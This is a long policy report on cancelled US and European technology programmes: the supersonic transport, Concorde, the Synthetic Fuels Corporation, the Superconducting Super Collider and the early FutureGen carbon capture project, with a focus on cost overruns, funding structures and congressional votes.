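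In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), Primack and von Hippel, two physicists who sympathised with the project's critics, estimated the damage from sonic booms. They assumed that 400 aircraft would each fly 10,000 supersonic miles a day over land with 60 people per square mile, and that the booms would reach a strip 50 miles wide. Counting one exposure each time a boom reached a person, that comes to more than 4 trillion exposures a year. In earlier tests the government had paid about $600 per million exposures, and at that rate the damage would be nearly $3 billion a year. The National Bureau of Standards calculated a lower payment of $222 per million, which would still mean about $1 billion a year.

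### The report the White House withheld

In 1963 Kennedy told Congress that unsolved technical problems, poor economics or intolerable sonic booms might justify redirecting or ending the American project. He did not set a threshold for any of them or say who would judge, so they were warnings rather than a rule for when to stop.

Richard Nixon ordered a reassessment of the SST when he became president in January 1969. Two reviews followed, which Bugos partly merges in his account. A committee of senior officials divided into panels, which doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets and found that a very high percentage of people who heard its booms would find them intolerable. Nixon also asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for an independent assessment. DuBridge assembled a panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen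 bomb. The panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototypes.

DuBridge had reached a similar conclusion in March 1969, when he wrote that the government should not subsidise a device that had neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. On 23 September Nixon nevertheless announced that the project would continue, because he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. His transportation secretary promised that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States.

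Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin, obtained the committee's papers before Congress next voted on the project's funding, but the White House would not give him the Garwin report. DuBridge and the presidential assistant John Ehrlichman said the report consisted of opinions and recommendations prepared for the president. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the project. That month he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith that industry would solve the remaining problems. When a congressman questioned him about this, he replied that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

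Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, two environmental groups, sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The Act gives anyone a right to federal agency records, with nine exemptions. The government argued that DuBridge's office was part of the president's staff rather than an agency, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

The appeal court reversed that decision on 13 April 1971. Chief Judge Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, accepted that an office which only advised the president might not be an agency. But this office had also inherited the job of evaluating federal science programmes, which Congress had first given to the National Science Foundation. A report written as part of that job was an agency record, even if the president had asked for it. The court sent the case back for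 the trial judge to apply the exemptions. Advice might stay secret, but the government would normally have to release facts. The judge could read the report in private and remove whatever was protected.

Judge Wilkey, who agreed with the result, explained that governments keep such advice confidential because officials speak more frankly in private and because the public should hold the president, rather than his advisers, responsible for a decision. These are good reasons to protect advice, but they are weaker when an official who refuses to release a report also describes it misleadingly in public.

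The White House released the report in August 1971, after Congress had cancelled the aircraft. The release ended the lawsuit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971), so the court never decided how much of the report the government could have withheld.

Earlier publication might not have changed much. The committee's papers were almost as damaging, and Congress still voted for the money by a wide margin in late 1969, after they came out. Garwin himself had more influence than his report. DuBridge had mentioned the panel in public, so congressional committees invited Garwin to testify in 1970. He told them that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one. He also calculated that an SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets at once. The SST's noise level was 125 decibels against the 108 allowed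 for a jumbo jet, a fiftyfold difference in sound power.

### How Congress ended it

The project's main defenders in the Senate were Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington state, where Boeing was based. They chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in other spending. After opponents won only nineteen votes in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have won half of those too.

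Their advantage disappeared once the SST became a national issue. William Shurcliff, a physicist who worked on the campaign in his evenings, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and sent newspapers maps of the areas the booms would affect. Russell Train, who chaired the government's own environmental council, testified in May 1970 that a large fleet might damage the ozone layer. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

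In May 1970 the House approved fiscal 1971 funds for the supersonic transport (SST) by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate voted 52 to 41 against them. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the money in their compromise, which the House accepted but the Senate rejected on 29 December (Eno Center for Transportation, *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act*, 2023). Congress then extended funding only until March 1971 and required a separate vote on the SST (Bell, *Congress and the Supersonic Transport, 1960-1971*, 1974).

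On 18 March the House voted 215 to 204 against further money. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against an amendment to restore $134 million for the two prototypes. Nixon had lobbied senators personally, but 17 Republicans voted against him, according to Time's *How the SST Died*.

The project then nearly came back. On 12 May the House voted to use the money for closing it down to continue it instead, and members argued that ending the project might cost more than finishing the prototypes. Estimates of the cost of finishing ranged from $200 million to $1 billion. The House later approved $97.3 million in termination costs, and Congress also returned $58.5 million to airlines that had invested in the project, although their contracts ruled out a refund. Stopping cost about $156 million, less than the lowest estimate for finishing. The Senate ended the project on 19 May by 58 votes to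 37.

Historians differ on the main reason Congress stopped funding the SST. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, thinks sonic booms were the key to the opponents' victory, while Primack and von Hippel think Congress mainly decided it had better uses for the money. The two explanations overlap, because the promise not to fly supersonically over land left the SST with fewer routes and made it harder to sell.

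Annual funding made the vote possible. Magnuson and Jackson had to win every time to keep the project going, and no foreign partner could sue if they lost. Annual funding also made the project unstable. Bugos found that it sometimes ran from month to month, which made the companies less willing to commit themselves.

### What Concorde's supporters say it gained

Supporters of each aircraft had warned that the other would take the market. After Congress stopped funding the American airliner, Concorde no longer faced its most serious competitor, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. The American industry therefore lost very little by leaving the market to Concorde.

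A better argument for Concorde is that it taught European companies to build aircraft together and so prepared the way for Airbus, now one of the world's two largest makers of airliners. In May 1965, four months after Britain agreed to honour the treaty, Jenkins and his French counterpart agreed to set up a joint study of a large subsonic "aerobus", according to Hansard (1965). Sud Aviation, the French company that built Concorde with the British, became a founding partner in Airbus. Engineers' experience with Concorde's electrical flight controls was useful for the Airbus A320, which introduced digital controls in the 1980s.

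But Britain left the Airbus project in 1969, while still paying for Concorde. *Perfidious Albion?* is a study of that withdrawal. A British company kept making the wings, but Britain did not return as a full partner until 1979. France and Britain were also building helicopters, missiles and the Jaguar military jet together in the 1960s, according to *History Today*, so their companies had other ways to learn to cooperate. Concorde may have helped Airbus, especially in France, but governments that wanted a European airliner industry could have spent the money on an aircraft that airlines wanted to buy.

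## The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980 to 1986

In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, an independent federal body, to help private companies make substitutes for oil and gas from coal, shale and tar sands. At Clinch River and in the supersonic airliner programmes, governments had paid companies to build one new machine. In most cases, the corporation would instead pay only if a company's fuel sold for too little or the company could not repay its lenders. Congress abolished it less than six years later, by which time it had supported only a few projects.

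### Half a million barrels a day

The Iranian revolution of 1979 set off the second sharp rise in oil prices in six years. *A Billion Here, A Billion There* (Contratto, 1980) puts imported crude oil at about 17 per cent of American energy supply that year. The House approved a $3 billion programme to support synthetic fuel, and the Senate expanded it to $88 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985). The economist Hans Landsberg writes in Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* that the larger figure came from a rough estimate of what a tax on oil companies' windfall profits would raise, not from an estimate of what the plants would cost.

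The *Energy Security Act* (1980) set synthetic fuel production targets of 500,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Landsberg estimated that a plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and use about 7 million tons of coal a year. Meeting the first target would have taken ten such plants within seven years, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion. Nobody in the country had yet built one. In 1987 the programme's largest plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, made the equivalent of about 23,000 barrels a day, less than 5 per cent of the 1987 target.

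Congress included a stage gate, a planned decision point at which a funder releases, changes or refuses the next round of funding. The first $20 billion was to support ten to twelve plants, each the first of its kind. The other $68 billion, for about 40 more plants, would become available only if Congress approved a production strategy that the corporation had to submit by June 1984. The Energy Department could use up to $5.2 billion of the first $20 billion to start projects while the corporation was hiring staff, which left the corporation about $15 billion.

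### Promises instead of grants

Congress told the corporation to prefer three kinds of promise to lending money itself or becoming a partner in a plant.

Under a price guarantee, the corporation and a company agreed on a fuel price when they signed the contract. The company then sold its fuel on the open market, and the corporation paid the difference if the market price was lower. The agreed price was supposed to include the smallest subsidy that would persuade the company to build. The corporation had to review each guarantee within ten years of the plant's first production.

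Under a purchase agreement, the corporation bought the fuel and resold it or passed it to another agency, with the Defense Department having first refusal. It normally paid the market price on delivery, so the producer could be sure of a buyer but not of a price. It could pay more if a project needed it, and the agreement then cost about as much as a price guarantee. The European Union's plan to buy computing time from its AI gigafactories is a promise of this kind.

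Under a loan guarantee, the government promised to repay a company's lenders if the company could not. The guarantee could cover up to 75 per cent of a plant's estimated cost. The company could also ask for a guarantee on half of any increase up to double the estimate, and on 40 per cent of any increase beyond that. Once the cost passed two and a half times the estimate, Congress could veto further help. These terms were stricter than those at Clinch River, where the government had agreed to pay for the whole overrun.

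### Why a price guarantee looks free

Suppose the government guarantees $60 a barrel for ten years to a plant that makes 10,000 barrels a day, or 3.65 million a year.

| Market price of oil | Government pays per barrel | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $20 | $73 million | $730 million |
| $20 | $40 | $146 million | $1.46 billion |

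Under a guaranteed price of $60 a barrel, the government pays nothing when oil costs $80 and the country badly needs the plant's fuel. If oil falls to $20, the plant loses its purpose because the country can import fuel for a third of the guaranteed price, but the government has to provide two-thirds of the plant's revenue.

Officials who sign a price guarantee when oil is expensive, and expect it to stay expensive, will forecast that the guarantee will cost nothing. The same expectation makes the plant look necessary, so a mistake about oil prices undermines both conclusions. The Heritage Foundation, a critic of the corporation, thought the House's original $3 billion proposal had seemed reasonable because the subsidies would cost nothing unless oil-exporting countries cut their prices.

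Congress required each contract to state the government's maximum liability in dollars, and the Treasury had to set aside that amount. This limit protects taxpayers, but it can end support early. If the limit in the example were $500 million, oil at $20 a barrel would exhaust it in less than three and a half years. The owners would then receive only the $20 and would probably close the plant, so the government would have paid the maximum for a short period of production.

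A price guarantee is still safer for the government than a loan guarantee, because the government pays only for fuel that the plant makes. Union Oil's shale plant in Colorado had a $400 million price guarantee from the Energy Department. By early 1986 technical problems had kept the plant from working properly, but the government did not have to pay for fuel the plant had not made. Under a loan guarantee, the government would have owed the lenders if the owners had defaulted, whatever the reason.

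### Two projects in four years

According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), the Energy Department helped three projects before the corporation took over: Union Oil's plant, the oil company TOSCO's share of the Colony shale project in Colorado, and Great Plains. Exxon, Colony's main owner, stopped work there in May 1982.

By the spring of 1984 the corporation had added only two projects, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. It had promised price guarantees of $120 million to the Cool Water plant in California, which turned coal into gas to generate electricity, and $620 million to a coal gasification plant in Louisiana. The total of $740 million was about 5 per cent of the money available to it.

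The corporation's first president, Victor Schroeder, resigned in August 1983 after several allegations, including that he had charged the corporation $25,000 for interest on his home loan. His successor, Victor Thompson, resigned after two months. Thompson had not told the other directors that federal regulators were investigating a bank he used to run. While a director, he had also tried to sell shares in that bank to an oilman seeking subsidies from the corporation. His departure left the board with too few members to do business legally. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1984), the record of two hearings, members also complained that the corporation was reluctant to share information with Congress.

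The corporation's task was difficult even without these scandals. Landsberg thought its managers judged applicants by their creditworthiness, as investment bankers would. But the law allowed them to help only projects that could not raise enough private money on reasonable terms.

Some participants in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Synthetic Fuels Corporation oversight* (1984) blamed bad management rather than the programme itself. But better managers would probably have signed more contracts before oil prices fell, which would have lost the government more money.

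### Great Plains

Great Plains, owned by five energy companies, was the country's first commercial-scale plant for making natural gas from coal. In January 1982 the Energy Department guaranteed up to $2.02 billion in loans, or 75 per cent of the project's cost, and the Treasury's own bank lent the money. If the owners defaulted, the government could take the plant but could not pursue them for the rest of the debt.

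Great Plains was one of the few large projects to be built both on time and within budget. The owners finished it in December 1984, and by the following July it had cost $2.07 billion, including testing, against a planned maximum of $2.76 billion.

The difficulty was the price of gas. Four pipeline companies had agreed to buy the plant's output for 25 years, but for the first five years the price could not exceed that of fuel oil, which was falling. GAO's *Status of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1985) compares the owners' forecast when they received the guarantee with one they made three years later:

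| | Forecast in January 1982 | Forecast in May 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price in 1985, per million British thermal units | $10.34 | $5.59 |
| Gas price in 1990, per million British thermal units | $15.48 | $4.47 |
| Total profit or loss by 1996, before tax | $2.2 billion profit | $2.8 billion loss |
| Further capital needed to stay solvent | $86 million | $3.7 billion |

In September 1983 the owners asked the Synthetic Fuels Corporation for a price guarantee as well, and two months later they warned they might leave without one. Negotiations lasted almost two years, partly because of vacancies on the corporation's board. In July 1985 the board agreed in principle to up to $720 million, provided that the Energy Department gave the owners longer to repay their loans. The energy secretary refused because he doubted that the deal would keep the plant running for long at a reasonable cost to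 taxpayers.

The owners left the project on 1 August 1985 and defaulted on $1.54 billion. They lost about $537 million of their own money, which they had already spent. Staying could have required billions more, and the terms of the loan let them leave without paying the rest of the debt.

The default cost the government $1.64 billion including interest, according to GAO's *An Overview of DOE's Ownership and Divestiture of the Great Plains Project* (1989). The government took over the Great Plains plant, which on average produced slightly more gas than its designers had planned. Over the next three years the plant's revenue exceeded its operating expenses by $110 million because the pipeline companies still had to pay well above the market price for its gas. They, and probably their customers, therefore bore part of the cost of keeping it open.

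In October 1988 the government sold the plant to Basin Electric, a neighbouring power cooperative, for $85 million and a share of future revenue. The Energy Department valued the sale at about $600 million. GAO's valuation was lower, at about $203 million, mainly because the department had counted $300 million in tax credits that the buyer agreed not to claim. On GAO's valuation, the government lost roughly $1.4 billion on the guarantee.

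### Why Congress could close it

Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and companies withdrew their proposals. In 1984 Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half and dropped the production target. It never released the $68 billion. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation cited a recent projection that synthetic fuel would cost $92 a barrel, while many analysts expected oil to cost less than $50 in 1990. Carter-era planners had expected about $115.

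The 1980 law allowed the president to close the corporation early, but not before September 1992. Congress could close it sooner by passing another law. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill to shut the corporation down the following spring. A law of 7 April 1986, summarised in the U.S. Code's *Sections 8791 to 8793 omitted*, barred new awards and gave the directors 60 days to leave.

The corporation was much easier to end than Clinch River, and ending it cost little, because it had signed few contracts and was not building a plant of its own. Nobody could argue that stopping would waste a half-finished project. Most of the companies that might have lobbied for it had already given up on synthetic fuel, and the few with contracts had little reason to object because the Treasury took over the government's existing obligations.

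Great Plains was harder to abandon because the plant was already built and its revenue covered its running costs. The government kept it open after the default even though it had lost most of the money it had guaranteed.

### Madness or insurance

Synthetic fuels are one of six case studies of federal technology programmes in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Cohen, Noll and colleagues. They argue that the goals were unattainable from the start and that the government's own studies had predicted net losses of billions of dollars. In *A New Technology Policy for the United States* (1993), the economist Murray Weidenbaum quotes their conclusion that the "entire synfuels program had a quality of madness to it." He puts the waste at $3 billion and thinks that ending price controls on oil did far more to reduce dependence on imports than the programme did.

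The main defence of the programme is that it was insurance against a long oil shortage, worthwhile even if no shortage came. Harry Perry made this case early in the Reagan administration, in Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels*. He admitted that synthetic fuel could not quickly replace lost imports, but argued that in a long shortage, a country that had already built a few plants could build more with less delay.

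This argument justifies a much smaller programme than the one Congress created. A country can insure against a sudden embargo by storing oil, and the same 1980 law ordered the president to resume filling the national reserve. Insuring against a long shortage requires knowing how to build the plants, and building a few can provide that knowledge. Perry therefore wanted to test several technologies in the smallest plants that would yield reliable information. Landsberg, who thought abolishing the corporation could be unwise, also believed its main goal should have been learning rather than production.

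The National Academies' *Government Support for Civilian Technology* criticised the programme's inflexible targets but found it had shown that large plants could be built and run to specification. This knowledge proved less useful than the programme's defenders had hoped, because when oil prices rose again in the 2000s, American companies responded mainly by extracting oil and gas from rock that ordinary wells could not tap, rather than by making fuel from coal.

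## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1987 to 1993

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US Department of Energy (DOE) began to build beneath farmland south of Dallas, Texas. President Reagan approved it in January 1987. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the federal government and the state of Texas had spent about $2 billion. Unlike the breeder reactor, the supersonic airliners and the synthetic fuel plants, the collider did not need customers. Falling oil or uranium prices therefore could not weaken the case for it, and Congress argued mainly about its cost and who would pay.

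### What the machine was for

A collider speeds up two beams of particles in opposite directions and crashes them together. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. In the 1980s physicists wanted to know why the known particles have such different masses. The leading theory involved a particle nobody had seen, the Higgs boson, but did not predict its mass.

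The collider would have sent protons around a 54-mile tunnel and smashed them together at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV). That was more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago. About 10,000 magnets, cooled almost to absolute zero, would have steered and focused the beams.

Riordan (2016), a physicist who became the project's historian, thinks the choice of 40 TeV was mainly political. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had discovered two important particles before the Americans could, and was planning a 14 TeV collider for a tunnel already under construction. An American machine of 20 TeV would have been too similar to restore the lead that the Reagan administration wanted. But physicists also had a scientific reason for the higher energy, because the Higgs boson might have been much heavier than it turned out to be. When Wolfgang Panofsky,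 the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, suggested 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, an expert panel unanimously kept 40 TeV.

### From $5.3 billion to more than $11 billion

In 1987 DOE told Congress that the collider would cost $5.3 billion and open in 1996. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989 and to $8.25 billion in January 1991, with the opening now due in 1999. In June 1993 GAO told a House subcommittee that even this estimate was too low (Rezendes 1993, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*). All these figures include expected inflation.

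The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996) divides the growth since 1989 by cause:

| Cause | Added to the $5.9 billion estimate |
|---|---|
| Changes to the design | $2.3 billion |
| Slower funding | $2.0 billion |
| Further risks, if nobody managed them | $1.5 billion |
| Known costs missing from the estimate | $1.2 billion |

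Together these bring the cost to $12.9 billion, or $11.4 billion if managers had avoided all the further risks.

The laboratory changed the design once it had a real site. Experience with a German accelerator, and simulations of the ten million laps that protons would make while the ring was filling, suggested that the original magnets were too narrow. The laboratory widened their opening from 40 to 50 millimetres and doubled the energy at which protons entered the main ring. A 1994 chronology by a panel of physicists, reproduced in RootsWeb's *Super Collider*, records wide agreement among experts that a reliable machine needed these changes. Much of the cost increase therefore came from finding out what a working collider would cost, as had happened at Clinch River when engineers finished the detailed design.

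In January 1991, DOE gave Congress an estimate of $8.25 billion for the redesigned collider, although three reviews had produced higher estimates, from $8.4 billion to $11.8 billion. The highest came from DOE's own independent cost estimators, who thought the laboratory's figures were unachievable. The Congressional Budget Office's *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988) had already used DOE's record of cost changes on earlier accelerators, a simple form of reference class forecasting, to estimate construction alone at $6.4 billion. The laboratory then expected construction and start-up together to cost at most $4.8 billion.

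DOE also left out about $500 million for the detectors that would record the collisions, $400 million for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring opened, and several smaller items. It expected to pay for these from other sources. Officials replied that they had always estimated accelerators this way and that the 1991 baseline report had disclosed examples of the missing costs, but members of Congress still had to add up the total themselves.

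Annual budget decisions caused the $2 billion of added cost attributed to slower funding. Congress gave the project $182 million less than DOE requested for 1992 and 1993 combined, and President Clinton's first budget then extended construction by three years. DOE estimated that each year of delay cost about $400 million. About $6.6 billion of the 1991 budget was still unspent, so inflation of 3 per cent would account for about $200 million of the yearly cost. The rest was mostly the cost of keeping a laboratory of 2,000 people open for longer. In constant prices, slower funding therefore probably added nearer $1 billion than $2 billion to the overrun.

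### Why the accounts showed a saving

Universities Research Association (URA), a non-profit group of 79 universities, ran the laboratory for DOE. Its contract required a cost and schedule control system, which compares the work done with the money spent. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) explains the method with a hypothetical crew that is due to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million but digs 7,000 feet for $8 million. At the planned price the finished work is worth $7 million, a figure known as earned value, so the tunnel is $3 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget. A manager who compared only the $8 million spent with the $10 million planned might think the project was saving money.

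URA won the contract in January 1989 but gave the system low priority until May 1992. When it produced its first complete report in January 1993, it told DOE not to use the numbers for analysis. Its accounts for October 1992 showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but they omitted $22 million of extra tunnelling work that DOE had approved in July. Including that work would have turned the saving into a deficit of $19.9 million.

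URA was even slower to recognise higher magnet costs. According to Rezendes, it signed two development contracts in July 1991 for $117 million more than the baseline allowed, but did not begin to recognise the increase until April 1993 because it hoped that savings on later magnets would make up the difference. The construction subcontractor retroactively rewrote its reports. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the reports showed a programme $47.6 million over budget one month and on budget the next.

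Some subcontractors had working control systems, so GAO asked DOE to extrapolate from their figures. By August 1992 the subcontractor responsible for the tunnels and buildings was 51 per cent over budget and 19 per cent behind schedule. If the overspending continued at that rate, it would exceed its $1.25 billion baseline by $630 million.

The projected overrun of $630 million was more a warning than a firm forecast, because the subcontractor had spent only about 12 per cent of its budget. One large source of the overrun was architects' and engineers' fees, which fall early in a project. The first five tunnel contracts came to $31 million less than the $146 million planned, but GAO expected shafts and cooling equipment to use up nearly all the savings on tunnelling.

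DOE later accepted that the missing system had hampered its management, but argued that a working one would not have prevented the main cost increases. The inspector general's breakdown supports DOE, since no accounting system would have prevented the increases caused by wider magnets and slower funding from Congress. But without reliable accounts, nobody could show which increases were under control. In July 1993, a month after Rezendes testified, supporters circulated a fact sheet claiming that the project was below budget.

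DOE had also left itself poorly placed to check. In March 1990 the contractors had about 500 people in Texas, while the federal government had one permanent official from the project office and six support staff. The project director reported directly to the energy secretary, bypassing the offices that normally reviewed accelerators, and routine reviews of URA's systems began only in 1993. DOE then sent more staff, and relations with the physicists deteriorated. The laboratory's director reportedly called this oversight "the revenge of the C students", according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

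### Waiting for Japan

The 1991 baseline relied on $1.7 billion from foreign governments and $875 million from Texas. Texas paid as agreed, but foreign contributions amounted to about $15 million by December 1992. None of the seven countries that officials approached ever gave cash, though Russia, China and India sent equipment or materials.

Some of the foreign contributions DOE expected were never realistic. It had counted on $25 million from Canada, more than Canada's annual budget for particle physics. A British research official said Britain had made no commitment and would have spent the money on CERN.

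DOE hoped that Japan would be the largest foreign contributor. Japan hesitated because it doubted that Congress would keep supporting the collider, and the lack of Japanese money made Congress less willing to support it. Early in 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion, but Clinton never sent it. In memos that Riordan found in Clinton's presidential library, the president's advisers objected that the request might seem to take priority over Japanese aid to Russia.

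Starting without foreign commitments left the project dependent on money it had no means of obtaining. DOE argued afterwards that demanding those commitments first would have given other countries a veto over an American project. In 1990 the House passed a bill capping federal spending at $5 billion and requiring foreign partners to cover 20 per cent of the cost. DOE's baseline in January 1991 put the federal share at $5.6 billion, and work continued.

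### Texas and the votes in Congress

Twenty-five states competed for the collider. DOE chose Texas in November 1988, the same week George Bush, who had made his career there, won the presidency. Energy Secretary John Herrington said that Texas had the highest technical ratings, but officials in some losing states blamed politics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Picked for Super Collider*. Several governors and members of Congress from those states then turned against the project.

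The House still voted 331 to 92 for construction in 1989, after Texas was chosen as the site, but the choice left the collider dependent on a few powerful Texans. By 1993 Bush had lost the presidency, and House Speaker Jim Wright and Senate finance chairman Lloyd Bentsen had left Congress. The laboratory claimed 20,000 orders in 46 states, but they were worth nearly $800 million in total, or about $40,000 each, too little to win many votes. The space station had similar cost problems, but its jobs were more numerous and more widely spread, and it survived in the House by one vote in June 1993.

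The House first voted against the collider on 17 June 1992, by 232 to 181, shortly after narrowly rejecting a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget. The Senate voted 62 to 32 to keep the project. Negotiators from the two chambers favoured the collider and put $517 million for it in the final bill, which the House accepted in September by 245 to 143, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992).

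The same sequence began again in 1993. The House voted 280 to 150 in June to end the project, and the Senate voted 57 to 42 in September to fund it in full. Supporters kept the House critics out of the negotiations and restored all the money. This time the House refused to accept the result, and on 19 October it voted 282 to 143 to tell its negotiators to terminate the collider, according to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993).

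New members of the House played a large part in the collider's defeat. In the key vote, 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted opposed it, and many had campaigned on cutting spending, as AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) notes. Few opponents criticised the science. Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who helped lead the campaign against the collider, called it good science that the country could not afford.

### What it cost to stop

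Congress gave DOE $640 million to close the project, and $95 million remained from the previous year. DOE had no firm estimate of the termination cost when Congress voted. Officials guessed $1.1 billion in October 1993, then estimated $695 million in February 1994 and $568 million in March. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) breaks down the last figure:

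| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Closing subcontracts | $173 million |
| Severance packages | $78 million |
| Restoring the site | $25 million |
| Administration, disposal, security and other costs | $292 million |

The cost estimate for the site fell by $85 million in a month, partly because consultants advised letting the tunnel fill with water instead of refilling it with earth. DOE let two of the 1,278 subcontracts run to completion. One needed another $544,000 of work, but cancelling it would have cost about $632,000.

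Texas wanted a refund of $539 million, which the $568 million did not include. Under the settlement DOE signed in November 1994, the state dropped its claims in return for $145 million in cash, a $65 million grant to finish the collider's first accelerator for cancer treatment, and land, buildings and equipment valued at $510 million. American Banker's *Collider payment will help Texas reduce lease debt* called the $720 million total a coup because it exceeded the state's investment. But most of it was property whose value depended on finding a use for it. By September 1995 Texas was trying to auction the accelerator and some office space, according to Down To Earth's *Super slump* (1995).

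DOE asked for another $180 million for 1995, partly to support new uses of the site, but Congress gave it nothing. The department still expected to pay for the closure and the settlement with the approximately $735 million it already had.

DOE had set aside equipment for possible use at the site and passed most of it to its other programmes. But in February 1995 about two-thirds of the 83,000 technical documents the laboratory had collected since the cancellation were still not indexed, although they were among the few things a later project could use.

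### How CERN finished its collider

The estimated cost of CERN's Large Hadron Collider also rose, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. These figures exclude much of the labour and the equipment that other countries contributed, so they are not comparable with the American totals. With those items included, the cost was nearly $10 billion.

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine, with engineers who had worked together for years. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb estimate in *Tunnel Visions* that building the Super Collider on a new site in Texas instead of next to Fermilab added about $2 billion to its cost. DOE estimated that building at Fermilab would save between $495 million and $1.03 billion, but it didn't count the value of Fermilab's staff. Riordan doubts that the government could have given so large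 a project to one state without a competition.

A council of member states governs CERN, usually by consensus, and some proposals for a "CERN for AI" take it as their model. When costs jumped in 2001, the council dealt with the problem without holding annual votes on whether to cancel.

This protection can carry bad projects through overruns as well as good ones. Britain and France also shielded Concorde from annual votes. CERN's preparation before construction is the stronger part of its record. The council had to consider the effect on other European science, and it approved the collider in 1996 only after countries outside CERN had promised money and equipment. The American project began without foreign partners and tried to recruit them afterwards.

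### Did Congress stop it too easily?

Supporters had good reason to complain. In its chronology, the panel found no technical obstacle to finishing the machine, and Congress had helped cause the overrun that it then cited as a reason to cancel. Schopper (1994), in *All Eyes on Europe*, called the decision tragic for science and for the laboratory's employees. O'Leary and the congressman George Brown said that abrupt cancellations made the United States an unreliable partner for future projects.

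Finishing the collider would have cost another $9 billion to $11 billion, while stopping cost about $0.7 billion. Congress therefore should have continued only if the finished collider, after running costs of about $270 million a year in 1988 dollars, was worth more than about $8 billion to $10 billion. Judging that it was worth less would be hard to call careless, especially when CERN in Europe was planning a cheaper machine, though CERN had not yet approved it. In 2012 CERN's collider, running at about half its design energy, found the Higgs boson. Nobody knows what the Super Collider's 40 TeV collisions would have shown.

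The existing plan was also the worst way to continue, because it depended on a later Congress agreeing to pay much more after 1997. Clinton's budget allowed $551 million for 1995 and little more in each of the next two years. The laboratory calculated that it could never finish on $550 million a year, because overheads and inflation would eventually consume most of the money.

Cancelling the project was also difficult. It took two years of votes, and the Senate saved it once. In April 1992, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* warned that Congress would become more likely to keep funding the project as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign money failed to arrive. Congress cancelled it when the work was about one-fifth complete, before the most expensive years.

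Congress would have done better to decide in January 1991, when DOE had the $11.8 billion estimate and major construction at the site was only beginning. It could then have chosen a smaller machine or a share in CERN's collider, to which the United States eventually contributed anyway.

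## US carbon capture demonstration plants, 2003 to 2017

In 2003, seventeen years after Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the Department of Energy (DOE) again began paying companies to develop new kinds of coal plant, this time to keep carbon dioxide out of the air. Its best-known project, FutureGen, ended twice without producing any electricity. DOE cancelled it in 2008 after comparing two cost estimates that were not comparable. DOE revived it in 2010 and spent about $200 million on a second version, more than twice its planned spending for the period before construction.

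### Capturing carbon dioxide

The exhaust of an ordinary coal-fired power station is only 10 to 15 per cent carbon dioxide. A capture plant separates the carbon dioxide, compresses it into a fluid and pipes it to porous rock more than 800 metres underground. Engineers can make the separation easier by turning the coal into gas and removing the carbon dioxide before burning it, or by burning the coal in oxygen instead of air. Compressing the carbon dioxide from an ordinary plant takes an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of the electricity the plant generates, according to GAO's *Clean Coal* (2009).

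A power company that captures carbon dioxide has less electricity to sell and higher costs. It gains nothing by doing so unless a law makes emissions expensive or an oil company wants the gas to push more oil out of an old field. Coal supplied about half of American electricity at the time and produced about a third of the country's carbon dioxide emissions, so the government paid for demonstration plants that companies had no reason to build alone. But the plants were unlikely to be profitable unless Congress passed a climate law.

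### A cancellation based on the wrong comparison

President George W. Bush announced FutureGen in February 2003. The 275-megawatt plant was meant to turn coal into gas, capture about 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide and make hydrogen. DOE agreed to cover 74 per cent of the cost, and a non-profit alliance of coal and electricity companies the other 26 per cent. The partners had to renew their agreement at several stages, so either could leave without the legal risk that Britain faced over Concorde.

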